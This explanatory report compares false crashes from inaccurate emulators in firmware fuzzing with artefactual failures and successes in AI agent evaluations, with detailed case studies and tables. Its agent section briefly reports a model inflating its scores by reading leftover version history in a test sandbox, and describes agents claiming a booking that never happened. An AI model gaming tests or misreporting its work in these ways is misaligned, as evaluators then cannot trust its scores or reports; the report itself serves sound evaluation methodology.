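# False failures from unrealistic test environments in firmware fuzzing and AI agent evaluation

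## Firmware emulators, agent evaluations and the meaning of a false positive

Firmware is the software inside a device that controls its hardware, such as the code in a drone, door lock, engine control unit or defibrillator. Security researchers look for bugs in it largely by fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Testing on the devices themselves is slow and hard to do in bulk, so researchers usually run the firmware on an ordinary computer inside an emulator, a program that imitates the device's processor. Most emulators imitate the processor far better than the hardware around it, so some of the crashes found this way could never happen on the device.

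Developers of AI agents test in a similar way. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, calling tools as it goes. Few testers want to try an unproven agent on real customers or live servers, so they give it a sandbox, simulated tools and sometimes a second language model to play the user. When the agent fails, the cause may be the agent or one of these substitutes, and the score alone does not show which. If a failure caused by a substitute is the same kind of error as a false crash in firmware testing, some of the firmware testers' remedies may also work for agent evaluations.

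### Firmware and its peripherals

The firmware discussed here runs on microcontrollers, which are small, cheap computers with a processor, memory and input/output units on a single chip. *P2IM* (Feng, Mera and Lu, 2019) gives the example of the STM32L010F4, which has a 32 MHz processor, 16 KB of permanent storage and 2 KB of working memory. This is too little for Linux, so manufacturers combine the drivers, a system library or tiny operating system, and the application into one block, which researchers call monolithic firmware. *SoK* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a typical program as an endless loop that takes input from the outside world, processes it, and responds through a motor or another actuator.

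All of that input and output passes through peripherals, the hardware units beside the processor core, such as serial ports, timers, radios and USB controllers. Firmware accesses them mainly through memory-mapped registers, which are addresses that look like memory to the program but lead to a peripheral. On the ARM Cortex-M family, the most common in such devices, these addresses are between 0x40000000 and 0x5fffffff. *Fuzzware* (Scharnowski, Bars and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a push button on one of the chip's pins, which the firmware checks by reading an address. Ordinary memory returns whatever the program last wrote there, but a register's value can change at any moment because something outside the chip has changed.

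Reading one character from a serial port involves three types of register. The firmware first writes the line speed to a control register. It then reads a status register repeatedly until one bit shows that a byte has arrived, and finally it reads the byte from a data register.

This constant checking ties up the processor, so hardware can also raise an interrupt, a signal that makes the processor pause its work, run a handler function and then resume. Bulk data can move by direct memory access (DMA), in which the peripheral writes straight to memory. The firmware sets a buffer and a transfer size, the transfer runs without the processor, and an interrupt signals that it has finished. DMA is less common than the other two mechanisms. Feng and colleagues found it in only 2 of their 70 sample programs, and Scharnowski and colleagues say it is mainly used in high-throughput hardware such as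 USB.

On a real chip, interrupts and status bits are consistent with each other. A serial port raises its "data arrived" interrupt only when data has arrived, and by then the status bit is already set. Driver developers rely on this consistency, usually without checking for it. An emulator that breaks it puts the firmware in situations its developers had no reason to expect.

### The fuzzing loop, and why firmware needs an emulator

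A modern fuzzer starts from a few sample inputs, alters one of them more or less at random, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. It keeps inputs that reach new code for further alteration and drops the rest. When the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input that caused the crash, and a person or another program later works out what went wrong.

A harness is code that converts a fuzzer's raw bytes into the form the program expects. *Orion* (2025), a paper on automating fuzzing work, warns that a poor harness can misuse the program's interface and cause spurious crashes. This problem affects ordinary desktop software too, but firmware has more ways of producing false crashes.

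A desktop program reads its input from a file in one piece, but firmware reads it register by register from several peripherals, so the fuzzer needs a way to supply input through them. Fuzzing on the device is slow because the device is slow. Some researchers tried a hybrid that runs the code in an emulator and forwards each peripheral operation to real hardware. Feng and colleagues report that this forwarding is three orders of magnitude slower than native input and output, and that one peripheral can serve only one fuzzing run at a time.

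Rehosting, which means running the firmware without the device, removes both limits. Its central difficulty is that the emulator must return a value whenever the firmware reads a register. The simplest solution is to return bytes from the fuzzer, and most rehosting tools refine that idea.

P2IM sorts registers into types by monitoring how the firmware uses them, and passes fuzzer bytes only to those that seem to carry raw data. Fuzzware analyses the code around each register access to find which bits the firmware uses. In one serial-port function that Scharnowski and colleagues work through, the firmware reads at least twelve bytes from registers to obtain one byte that matters, so a naive fuzzer would waste 92% of its input there.

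The values P2IM returns are not necessarily true to the hardware, and Feng and colleagues did not intend them to be. They accept a value if it passes the firmware's internal checks and lets execution continue, whether or not a real peripheral would ever produce it. They judged this sufficient for fuzzing, but expressly not for testing whether the firmware functions correctly. This was a reasonable tradeoff for reaching a lot of code, but it leaves open whether a crash in that code would also happen on real hardware.

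The detection of crashes is crude too. Microcontrollers lack much of the memory protection that stops a faulty desktop program early. Firmware fuzzers therefore work, as Li and colleagues explain, from a coarse map of memory, and they record a failure in any of four cases:

- the firmware reads, writes or executes outside the mapped regions;
- it violates a region's permissions, for example by writing to read-only code;
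- it reaches an instruction that the emulator does not support;
- it hangs, which in the tools Hoedur and MultiFuzz means three million basic blocks (straight-line stretches of code) without consuming any input.

An unsupported instruction may reflect only a gap in the emulator, and a hang may mean only that the firmware is waiting for a signal that no emulated peripheral sends.

### Two uses of "user-mode"

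Writers on emulation distinguish user-mode from full-system emulation, but they disagree about where the line falls for microcontrollers. The terms have a clear meaning in QEMU, the open-source emulator that many of these tools are built on. Its system emulation models an entire machine, including the processor, memory and devices, and can run an operating system. Its user-mode emulation runs a single process compiled for one kind of processor on another kind. Tharindu, Jayasena and Mishra (2026) note in *SysFuSS* that in user-mode emulation the host computer's operating system handles system calls and input/output, while the kernel, drivers and peripherals are left out.

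Monolithic firmware fits neither description well, because it has no separate operating system whose calls an emulator could hand to the host, and its drivers are part of the program under test. *Stateful Embedded Fuzzing with Peripheral-Accurate SystemC Virtual Prototypes* (Ghinami, Pontes Tresolavy and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless classes Fuzzware and P2IM with the user-mode simulators, on the ground that neither models peripherals. Li and colleagues, who survey 24 firmware analysis tools, put the same two under a stage that they describe as aiming at full-system emulation. They too have a reason, since the whole software stack runs from start-up onwards with no physical hardware. Feng and colleagues described their own tool, P2IM, as "approximate MCU emulation" (MCU means microcontroller), which is probably the fairest of the three descriptions.

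The disagreement is over words, since everyone is describing a processor emulator that returns inferred or fuzzed register values. The important question for false crashes is whether the emulator models the state of the peripherals. Ghinami and colleagues use a more useful term, "stateless", for emulators that don't. In a stateless emulator, consecutive reads from the same register may return unrelated values, because no device logic keeps them consistent.

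Where a register's value has no effect on the firmware's behaviour, Fuzzware treats the register as ordinary memory and returns the last value written to it. But it doesn't model any link between one register and another, or between data and interrupts. By default, it fires each enabled interrupt in turn after a set number of basic blocks, whether or not the real peripheral would have raised one.

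In the stateful alternative of Ghinami and colleagues, the fuzzer sends bytes to a software model of the serial port as if they had come down the wire. The model then updates its own registers and raises the interrupt, so the simulated hardware's response is not random even though the data are.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

An agent evaluation also has a system under test, an environment built for the test, and a rule for deciding what counts as failure. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a small example. In its "capture the flag" task, the agent must find a hidden string of text on a Linux machine. The machine is a sandbox, in this case an isolated Docker container. Two tools let the model run shell commands and Python code inside it. A loop of code around the model, called the scaffold or agent harness,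 passes each command to the tool and returns the result. The agent is limited to 30 messages and three attempts at an answer. A one-line scorer checks whether the flag appears in what the agent submits.

Other evaluations need a user for the agent to talk to. In τ-Bench, which tests customer service for shops and airlines, a second language model plays the customer while the agent looks up bookings and issues refunds. This simulated user is part of the agent's environment, much as a serial port is part of the firmware's, and it can introduce its own errors.

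The scorer may be a program, a model or a person, and it may look at different evidence. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which is the full record of a run, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment at the end. An agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation, and a scorer that reads only the agent's closing message will miss the discrepancy.

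Both fields took the word "harness" from ordinary software testing, where it meant the drivers and stubs that a test suite needs to run. A stub stands in for a real component and returns fixed or simplified answers. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025) traces the fuzzing term to this origin and treats stubs as less relevant to fuzzing. That is fair for a desktop library, which comes with most of what it needs. But stubs matter in rehosted firmware, where every emulated register is one, and an agent evaluation may consist of little more than stubs and the agent.

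An agent's reported score therefore reflects the complete configuration of model, harness and environment, not just the model (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators have not yet settled how to handle the harness and environment. The NAAIMES (2026) best-practice document, hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes agent evaluations because scaffolding design, sandbox configuration and other factors raise their own methodological questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, states at the outset that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

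### What counts as a false positive

*FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for firmware fuzzers, uses "false positive" to mean a reported crash that would never occur on real hardware.

People also use "false positive" more loosely, for any report that the software's maintainers reject. *FuzzAgent* (2026), which describes an AI system for fuzzing software libraries, includes a report of an input that made the video library libvpx run out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the format permits frames of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels and they expect large frames to need a lot of memory. The failure was real, in that any user could reproduce it, but nobody meant to fix it. Better emulation removes crashes that could not happen on the real device, but it does not prevent reports like this one.

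The term "false positive" is easy to misapply to AI agents, because the same fault in a test environment can produce a false positive or a false negative, depending on what the test looks for. A capability test looks for ability, so if an agent fails because its sandbox was broken, the result is a false negative, since the agent has the ability and the test missed it. A misbehaviour test looks for conduct such as deceiving a user or disabling a safeguard. If the agent does this only because of some oddity in the test, the result is a false positive.

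The terms "artefactual failure" and "artefactual success" avoid the confusion. An artefactual failure is a failure recorded in a test that the test environment caused and that would not occur in the target environment, meaning the real device or deployment. An artefactual success is a success recorded in a test that the same system would not achieve in the target environment. In a misbehaviour test, "failure" means that the agent misbehaved.

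| Kind of test | What a "positive" is | Artefactual failure | Artefactual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware fuzzing | A crash | False positive (a "false crash") | False negative: the real device would crash |
| Capability test of an agent | Ability to do the task | False negative | False positive |
| Test of an agent for misbehaviour | Misbehaviour | False positive | False negative |

Here the test environment includes the task wording and the scorer, because either can cause a failure, just as a broken tool can. Anthropic gives examples of scores that were too low and too high. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. A researcher then found, among other faults, that the scorer marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. The repairs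 don't account for all of that gain, because a model in a different scaffold is in effect a different agent, but many of the original failures were evidently artefacts of the test. On some internal tests, Claude scored higher than it should have because it read the version history that earlier trials had left in the sandbox.

Both definitions depend on specifying the target environment, because a crash in nearly the same code can be realistic or a false positive based on what the hardware guarantees. Ghinami and colleagues planted a flaw in a drone's firmware so that it reads a length from a motion sensor and copies that many bytes without checking that they fit. They treat the resulting crash as realistic. Duong and colleagues describe a USB driver that also copies as many bytes as the hardware reports, but they class its overflow as a false positive because the real USB controller never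 reports more than the buffer can hold.

Whether a crash counts as a false positive also depends on what an attacker is assumed to control. Scharnowski and colleagues assume by default that an attacker controls the input that reaches the firmware, including sensor readings. Someone who trusts the sensors would count some of those crashes as false positives. Similarly, when an agent fails because a tool times out, the failure is an artefact of the test only if the deployed tool would have responded.

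Agents also complicate evaluation because their behaviour varies between runs. Scharnowski and colleagues built Fuzzware so that a given input always produces an identical run, even measuring time in basic blocks, which lets an analyst replay and classify a single crash. An agent that succeeds on 75% of trials fails one in four even when nothing is wrong with the sandbox, so one failed run may not reveal whether the sandbox caused it. The size of the artefactual error is therefore often the difference between the agent's success rates in the test and target environments, and testers seldom know the second rate.

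## How missing hardware models produce impossible crashes

Researchers can often trace a false crash back to the point where the emulator first did something the real chip would not. Most of the cases below come from Li and colleagues, who took their numbered samples from phone apps for smart devices and from other public sources. They traced bad values backwards through the machine code but did not replay the crashes on devices, so their conclusions depend on their understanding of the hardware.

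### Values the hardware never returns

Duong and colleagues describe a simple case in a USB driver. At start-up, the firmware sets the size of the USB controller's receive buffer by writing it to a register named RXFD, and reserves a buffer of the same size in memory. When a packet arrives, the controller stores it and raises an interrupt. The firmware then reads a byte count, BCNT, and copies that many bytes into its own buffer. It never compares BCNT with the buffer's size. The check is unnecessary on the real chip because the controller never reports a count larger than RXFD.

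Suppose, for example, that the firmware sets RXFD to 64. On the device, BCNT is then always between 0 and 64, so the copy always fits. In the emulator, the fuzzer supplies the value of BCNT, and nothing connects that value to the 64 that the firmware wrote earlier. If the fuzzer's next byte is 200, the firmware copies 200 bytes into a 64-byte buffer and overwrites the 136 bytes that follow it. Those bytes may include a function pointer, which is a stored address of code to run later. If they do, the firmware eventually jumps to an address made of fuzzer bytes, and the emulator records a crash some distance away from the USB driver. If the count is a single byte and the fuzzer picks all values equally often, about three quarters of the possible values (191 of 256) are too large.

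The missing comparison is still a weakness in the code. Duong and colleagues keep such crashes in their benchmark, marked as false, partly because they expose assumptions that may not hold on other hardware. If a manufacturer moved this driver to a USB controller that lacks the limit, the overflow would become a real bug.

Some registers hold addresses or offsets, but the usual emulator models sort registers only into configuration, status and data. In sample #820, the firmware reads a USB register at address 0x40005C50, whose bits 3 to 15 give the location of a table of buffers. Fuzzware treated the register as ordinary input and returned 0xF3F3F3F3. The firmware doubled this value, added it to the base address 0x4000603C and tried to read from the result. Both operations wrap around at 32 bits, so the result was 0x27E84822, where the emulator has no memory.

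The real register could not have produced that address. If its unused bits read as zero, the largest value it can hold is 0xFFF8. The same arithmetic then gives 0x4002602C, which is well inside the emulator's peripheral range.

Attempts to model more of the hardware can also produce impossible crashes. GDMA is an extension of Fuzzware that infers which areas of memory a peripheral fills by DMA, so the fuzzer can supply data there too. In sample #18803, it misclassified a pointer as incoming data. The fuzzer then overwrote the pointer, and the firmware crashed when it tried to fetch an instruction from an invalid address.

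An impossible value can also cause a crash indirectly, by making the program take the wrong branch. Sample #3349 crashes when it uses a null pointer, which holds zero because nothing has set it. Li and colleagues found that an inaccurate peripheral response had earlier sent the firmware down a branch that skipped the function meant to set the pointer. The instruction that crashes has nothing to do with the peripheral, which is one reason such crashes are hard to diagnose.

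Sometimes the firmware receives ordinary-looking data that real hardware would have blocked. Controllers for CAN, the message network used in vehicles, discard messages whose identifiers do not match a filter. Ghinami and colleagues found that under Fuzzware, the firmware received messages that the filter should have rejected.

### Interrupts at impossible times

On a real device, a peripheral interrupt reaches the processor only when three conditions hold, as Li and colleagues set out:

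- the firmware has enabled the interrupt in the central interrupt controller;
- the firmware has also set the enable bit in the peripheral's own registers;
- the hardware event has happened, for example because a byte has arrived.

Most firmware fuzzers, including Fuzzware, Hoedur and MultiFuzz, check only whether an interrupt is enabled in the central controller. If it is, they may fire it at any time. They usually rotate through the enabled interrupts, firing one about every 1,000 basic blocks, though some tools can let the fuzzer's input set the interval.

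Every crash in sample #2938 happens on entry to the handler for interrupt 21. The handler uses a function pointer that the firmware has not yet set, and the leftover value sends it to 0x20003C00. That address is in RAM, where the fuzzers' standard memory map does not allow code to run. On a real device, the firmware would have had to set up the peripheral before the interrupt could occur, and by then it would presumably have set the pointer too.

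Fuzzers can also fire interrupts that the firmware has deliberately switched off. In *FLEXEMU*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in the Bluetooth software of three small operating systems, Zephyr, NuttX and Mynewt/NimBLE. Such software contains critical sections, stretches of code during which an interrupt handler must not run because both use the same data. Zephyr and NuttX protect these sections by clearing the interrupt's enable bit in the peripheral. For instance, clearing the RXNEIE bit in the serial port of an STM32F4 chip stops the interrupt for received data. The central controller still lists the interrupt as enabled, so the fuzzers fire it anyway.

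In Zephyr's Bluetooth driver, an interrupt handler assembles incoming packets and a separate thread passes them on. The two share a variable that points to the current packet buffer. Lei and colleagues trace the crash as follows:

1. With the serial interrupt off, the thread obtains an empty buffer and stores its address in the shared variable.
2. The fuzzer fires the interrupt regardless. The handler completes a packet, puts it in a queue and sets the shared variable to null.
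3. The thread resumes where it left off, follows the null pointer and crashes.

Mynewt/NimBLE fails because the fuzzers' emulators use the wrong number of bits for the chip's interrupt priorities. These priorities decide whether one interrupt's handler can preempt another's. As a result, the emulators misread the priorities and run handlers in the wrong order, which breaks the system's task scheduler.

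However, a crash that depends on the timing of an interrupt is not necessarily false. Lei and colleagues also fuzzed the three systems with their own emulators, which model the enable bits, and found ten new bugs. One of them, in Zephyr, was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two pieces of code run in a particular order. Zephyr's developers acknowledged the bug, which an analyst would have missed by dismissing every crash with an oddly timed interrupt.

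These false crashes can also keep a fuzzer from reaching real ones. Lei and colleagues ran Fuzzware and Hoedur on the same three systems, five times each for 24 hours, and neither found any of the ten bugs. The comparison somewhat favours their own tool, because the list contains only bugs that it had already found. They had also repaired each bug between rounds of fuzzing so that it would not block the code behind it. Still, the case studies suggest a plausible reason why Fuzzware and Hoedur missed the bugs, since a run that crashes in the driver never reaches the Bluetooth code above it.

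### Registers that contradict each other

A stateless emulator can return values that are each possible on the real chip but could never occur together. The serial-port handler in sample #2691 depends on such a combination. It reads two registers to confirm that a byte has arrived, stores the byte at position `idx` in a receive buffer and adds one to `idx`. It then compares `idx` with `frameLen`, which records how much data has come in, and closes the frame if the two are equal.

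On the device, `frameLen` changes when the matching receive event happens, so it has a sensible value by the time the handler needs it. The fuzzers skip that event, fire the interrupt and return register values that satisfy both checks while `frameLen` is still zero. `idx` is 1 after the first byte and keeps increasing, so it never equals `frameLen`. The handler keeps storing bytes, writes past the end of the buffer and eventually causes the firmware to call an invalid function pointer.

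The emulator incorrectly reported that a byte had arrived at the serial port without making the other changes that come with an arrival on real hardware. Each response was plausible on its own, since a real serial port reports arriving bytes many times a second.

Ghinami and colleagues describe a shorter version of the same problem in Fuzzware. Firmware can check whether an external interrupt line has a signal waiting. Fuzzware sometimes returned 1, meaning yes, when nothing had happened on the line, and the firmware then ran the code that responds to a signal.

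With DMA, the contradiction is between a register and memory. Duong and colleagues show that a fuzzer may set the completion flag, or fire the completion interrupt, without filling the buffer. The firmware then processes the empty buffer as if it were a received message. They treat this mainly as a cause of missed bugs, because the code that handles real messages never gets any data. In this report's terms, the missing data is more likely to produce an artefactual success than a false crash.

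### Events that never come

Before sending a byte through a serial port, firmware waits in a loop for the "transmit register empty" flag, which a real port sets once the previous byte has gone. When Ghinami and colleagues ran the firmware of a two-wheeled balancing robot under P2IM, there was no model of the port to set the flag, so the firmware waited forever in its transmit function. P2IM reported four such hangs.

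Incorrect values can also cause false failures. In sample #15998, an unexpected value in a clock-control register causes an immediate and permanent hang. Sample #1179 loops until the fuzzer's time limit ends the run.

Even a fairly detailed hardware model can make firmware hang if it omits one update that the firmware is waiting for. Lei and colleagues' emulators use a language model to extract each peripheral's behaviour from the manufacturer's driver code, and they passed 65 of 66 unit tests. In the remaining test, the language model had left out one update to an analogue-to-digital converter, a unit that turns voltages into numbers, so the driver polled for that update indefinitely. Adding one line of code to the emulator fixed the problem.

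In other cases the event would eventually occur, but the fuzzer ends the run first. During normal start-up, sample #7658 pauses by running a countdown loop once for each millisecond of delay. A 1,500-millisecond pause takes more than three million basic blocks, enough for Hoedur and MultiFuzz to report a hang. On the device the pause would end normally, but the test counts it as a failure, and the fuzzer never reaches the code that follows.

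Delays that rely on a timer interrupt cause a related problem. The drone firmware in Duong and colleagues' benchmark waits for a tick counter to advance, and each tick needs another interrupt. If the interrupt handlers also read peripheral registers, every tick uses up fuzzer input, so the fuzzer must supply a much longer input to get through the delay. The tools AIM and AidFuzzer are meant to shorten such delays by firing interrupts when the firmware appears to be waiting, for instance when it executes a sleep instruction.

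A real hang can look like these. With their full peripheral models in place, Ghinami and colleagues saw the drone and robot firmware stall after setting up a timer. The firmware was waiting for a flag that the timer's interrupt handler should have set, but the handler never ran because a compile-time setting was missing. They count this as a genuine bug, and it was one in the program they tested. But they had first adapted both firmwares to a different driver library, so the original products may not contain it.

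### Wrong memory maps and unsupported instructions

Some false crashes come mainly from an incomplete memory map rather than from how a peripheral behaves. An emulator needs to know which addresses contain memory, but a firmware file taken from a product usually lacks this information. Fuzzers therefore use a generic map. Fuzzware, Hoedur and MultiFuzz share a map with one megabyte of working memory starting at 0x20000000, a block for peripherals starting at 0x40000000, a smaller block for system peripherals, and the firmware itself at whatever address the user gives. Any access outside these areas counts as a crash, even if the real device has memory there.

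Li and colleagues give four examples, and by their rough attribution this cause accounts for more false crashes than any other.

| Sample | What the real device has | What goes wrong in the emulator |
|---|---|---|
| #227 | An external peripheral at 0xA0001000 | The address is outside the map, so a legitimate access counts as a crash |
| #12123 | Extra working memory, in use at 0x60000AFC | The address is outside the map |
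| #3519 | More code near 0x1001CA01, beyond the 131,072 bytes in the file | The map has no code at that address |
| #2715 | Program code starting at 0x20001F40 | The code overlaps the generic working memory, and the permissions conflict |

The firmware's load address is also often a guess. Firmware contains absolute addresses, so if the emulator loads it in the wrong place, they are all off by the same amount. FirmXRay, a tool that recovers load addresses, tries candidates and picks the one that gives the most pointers plausible targets. In sample #2915, 48 of the 57 entries in the interrupt handler table point to the same address. These duplicates outweighed the other evidence, and FirmXRay chose 0x8A0C instead of 0x1000, an error of 31,244 bytes. Mistakes like this usually stop the firmware during start-up, before fuzzing has properly begun.

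The emulated processor may be incomplete too. Sample #3741 is drone firmware that uses floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions) for flight control. Fuzzware relies on an old version of the Unicorn emulator that does not support floating-point instructions, so the run crashes at the first one. Hoedur, which is built on QEMU, does not have this problem. MultiFuzz does not support some system instructions, including SVC, which firmware uses to request a service from its operating system.

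All three tools fail to handle one of the ways firmware can restart the chip. A restart is sometimes the correct behavior, but in the emulator it ends the run with an error. Li and colleagues found this problem in 94 samples.

These causes are the easiest to accept as artefacts, because the crash provides no evidence about the firmware's logic. They are also the easiest to fix in principle, since someone with the chip's manual can write down the correct memory map. But analysts of commercial firmware often do not know which chip it runs on. Li and colleagues could not identify even the vendor for 3,336 of their 4,571 samples.

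### Missing files and services in Linux-based firmware

Larger devices such as home routers run Linux, and their firmware consists of many separate programs. A tester usually wants to examine one of them, often the web server behind the router's settings page. That program rarely accesses hardware registers directly. It depends on the Linux kernel, device files and other programs that should already be running, any of which an emulator may fail to provide.

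Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *User-Space Dependency-Aware Rehosting for Linux-Based Firmware Binaries*, explain how the failures build on each other, with an example simplified from real cases. Three programs start in order. The start-up program, `rc`, configures the system and launches a background service, `http_manager`. The service sets up a block of shared memory and launches the web server, `httpd`, which then uses the shared memory to talk to the service. On the physical device this all works. In the emulator, four things can go wrong:

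- **E1:** `rc` reads a setting named `dns_hijack`, which the manufacturer's version of the kernel provides and the emulator's generic kernel does not. The missing entry leads to a null pointer, and `rc` crashes.
- **E2:** `rc` runs a program that waits for peripherals to appear. The emulator has no such peripherals, so the wait never ends.
- **E3:** `http_manager` reads a flash memory device and exits if the contents are wrong. A tester can patch out the check, but the data that the service needs are still missing, and its communication with the web server fails later.
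- **E4:** `httpd` looks for the shared memory, finds that nobody has created it, and quits.

A tester who looks only at the web server sees E4, although the web server has no fault. Creating the shared memory by hand is the obvious repair, but it doesn't work because `httpd` also needs a response from `http_manager`. Qin and colleagues argue that earlier tools relied too much on surface repairs such as creating dummy files. Their tool, FirmWell, runs the firmware's full start-up sequence, which typically involves more than a hundred processes. When something blocks the sequence, FirmWell looks for the process responsible and corrects the file or device value that process needed.

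The results support this explanation. FirmWell got working web servers from 6,490 of 14,049 firmware images, compared with 3,962 for Greenhouse, the best earlier tool, which runs the target program without the start-up sequence. FirmWell still failed on more than half of the images, so a complete start-up is evidently hard to reproduce even with a tool designed to do it.

Microcontroller fuzzers typically give the firmware values and interrupts that no hardware would produce, while Linux emulators more often leave out things the firmware needs. In both cases, the program that fails may be several steps removed from the emulator's error.

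### How the fuzzer's search adds to the problem

An emulator with these faults would produce some false crashes under any kind of testing. Fuzzing produces more because it keeps inputs that reach new code, even when the firmware can reach that code only in the emulator.

In the USB example, an oversized packet overwrites a neighbouring variable, and the changed variable sends the firmware into a routine it had not run before. The fuzzer records new coverage, keeps the input and makes many altered copies of it. Most of the copies still contain the oversized packet, so the fuzzer keeps exploring from the same impossible state. Duong and colleagues note that crashing inputs also influence which inputs a fuzzer works on next, so false crashes take up search time as well as the analyst's time.

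Ghinami and colleagues saw signs of this in a small application that receives CAN messages. Fuzzware reached about 3,100 edges (jumps from one basic block to another), while their own tool, which fully models the CAN controller, reached about 1,800. They attribute the difference to unrealistic paths. That is likely, given the many false crashes Fuzzware reported there. But they inspected only some of the crashes and did not check each extra edge, so their tool may have missed some edges that the firmware can reach on real hardware.

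A missing hardware model can also reduce coverage. On an application that passes data between two serial ports, Fuzzware reached 600 edges, while the tool with peripheral models reached 1,250. Without a model of the port, Fuzzware could not carry data from one port to the other, so much of the program never ran. The total coverage figure therefore does not show whether a missing model has caused code to run that would be unreachable on real hardware or has blocked code that would be reachable.

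Fuzzers can gain coverage by exploiting memory corruption. Duong and colleagues fuzzed the firmware of a thermostat with one known bug, then removed the bug and fuzzed it again, in an experiment with five 24-hour runs. More than 35% of the original coverage had come from exploiting the bug. Once an input has overwritten a return address or function pointer, the fuzzer can send the program almost anywhere, including into code it could not otherwise reach. The thermostat's bug was real, but an overflow that only the emulator permits would corrupt memory in the same way, and there is no reason to expect the fuzzer to exploit it less.

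Repeated runs can also make rare emulation errors likely to appear. If an error depends on a coincidence with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a one-in-a-million coincidence and three million runs, that is about 95%. One occurrence is enough if the input reaches new code, because the fuzzer then keeps that input.

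*DyMA-Fuzz* (2026), a paper on DMA in rehosted firmware, reports such a case. An older tool, DICE, detects the setup of a DMA transfer when firmware writes two values that look like memory addresses to neighbouring locations. Firmware seldom does this by accident in a single run. But when the researchers added DICE to MultiFuzz, which lets the fuzzer control all the peripheral registers, random values often produced the pattern over the millions of runs in a campaign, and DICE detected DMA transfers that the firmware had never set up. The researchers had to take some registers out of the fuzzer's control to make DICE work correctly.

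## How many reported firmware crashes are false, and what accuracy costs

The measured share of crash reports that are false ranges from under a tenth to nearly all. Part of this variation comes from the firmware and the emulator. The rest comes from how much the tester knows about the device and whether the tool counts a repeated crash once or hundreds of times.

### The same programs with and without peripheral models

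Ghinami and colleagues used Fuzzware, P2IM and their own tool, which simulates the peripherals, to fuzz four programs mentioned earlier, the drone and balancing-robot firmware and the serial-port and CAN applications. For this comparison they removed the bugs they had planted, leaving only those already in the code. Each campaign ran until the fuzzer stopped finding new edges.

| Program | Crashes, Fuzzware | Crashes, P2IM | Crashes, peripheral models | Edges, Fuzzware | Edges, P2IM | Edges, peripheral models |
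|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,750 | 1,500 | 1,750 |
| Robot | 14 | 4 | 1 | 1,500 | 300 | 2,100 |
| Serial ports | 0 | – | 0 | 600 | – | 1,250 |
| CAN messages | 876 | – | 1 | 3,100 | – | 1,800 |

P2IM has no results for the last two programs because its analysis phase had too many possibilities to explore and failed before fuzzing began. (The paper's text also gives percentage differences in coverage, but they do not match these edge counts.)

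Fuzzware reported 891 crashes in total, and the tool with peripheral models reported three, all of which Ghinami and colleagues count as genuine faults. Two are the timer hang described earlier, in the drone and the robot. The third is in the CAN driver. A standard CAN message carries at most eight bytes of data, and according to the controller's manual, the receiver should accept a longer one and ignore the excess. The driver dropped the whole message instead, so the application waited forever for data.

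This is strong evidence that peripheral models remove false crashes, but it doesn't show that all the uninspected reports were false. Ghinami and colleagues inspected only some of the crashes, and every one they inspected was false. They also could not measure how many real bugs their tool missed, because that would have required checking all of Fuzzware's reports. Their tool found all four planted bugs, two of them within the first 100 runs, but these were easy to trigger because each depended on a single unchecked byte.

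In the drone and robot rows, the fuzzers may have run different builds of the same firmware, which would make their edge counts less comparable. The flag that P2IM's robot run waited for belongs to the serial port of an STM32 chip, but the new tool simulated Nordic chips.

### Peripheral models from chip manuals

*What Your Firmware Tells You Is Not How You Should Emulate It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes SEmu, an emulator that avoids false crashes by taking peripheral behaviour from the manufacturer's manual. SEmu uses language-processing software to turn sentences in the manual into rules, each with a condition and an action.

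For the serial port of one NXP chip, one rule sets a status bit when the receive buffer holds at least a certain number of words. A second rule requests an interrupt if that status bit and the matching enable bit are both set. When the fuzzer supplies data, the emulator puts it in the buffer, the first rule sets the status bit, and that change triggers the second rule. The firmware therefore gets a "data received" interrupt only when there is data to read.

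The software extracted 3,602 rules from five manuals, but it got some wrong and missed others. At first, none of 66 small test programs could run, because firmware sets up the chip's clock when it starts and the clock rules were faulty. After Zhou and colleagues added 26 rules and corrected 21, all 66 passed. P2IM had passed 83% of them, and µEmu, another emulator that infers peripheral behaviour from the firmware, 95%.

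They also compared the order in which code ran in each emulator with recordings from two real boards. Their score runs from 0, for plain QEMU without the peripheral models, to 1, for a match with the hardware. It gives less weight to repeated stretches of code, because it rarely matters whether a waiting loop runs 100 times or 1,000. SEmu scored 1 on these tests, and the earlier emulators scored between 0.73 and 0.86.

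For the fuzzing experiment, Zhou and colleagues used 16 programs and ran each for 24 hours, five times. P2IM could run only 10 of them and µEmu 12. Adding up their results for each program gives these totals:

| Emulator | Crash reports | False crashes | Hang reports | False hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEmu | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P2IM | 389 | 27 | 353 | 353 |
| µEmu | 329 | 40 | 7 | 7 |

Only 7% of P2IM's crash reports are false, a much lower share than Fuzzware's on the CAN application. But the 362 reports of real crashes all came from three programs, which have eight distinct real crashes between them. In the other seven of the ten programs it could run, P2IM reported one crash each, and all seven were false.

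The repeats occur because AFL, the fuzzer used here, counts two crashes as different if the runs leading to them reached different edges. As Zhou and colleagues explain, randomly timed interrupts change the edges from run to run, so one fault can appear as many separate crashes. The same effect may have inflated Fuzzware's crash count in the CAN application, where the 876 crashes could come from a handful of emulation errors.

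Their test for a false report was also fairly narrow. They replayed each report on the emulator that had produced it and counted it as false if the failure did not happen again. An impossible crash that recurs on every replay would not be counted as false, so 27 may be too low.

### Firmware from commercial products

Both experiments used programs whose chip the researchers knew. Li and colleagues tested 4,571 firmware samples, a harder case because most came without source code, a memory map or the name of the chip. Only 2,468 passed a basic check that the load address was plausible, and 1,580 samples, about 35% of the original set, could be fuzzed with at least one tool.

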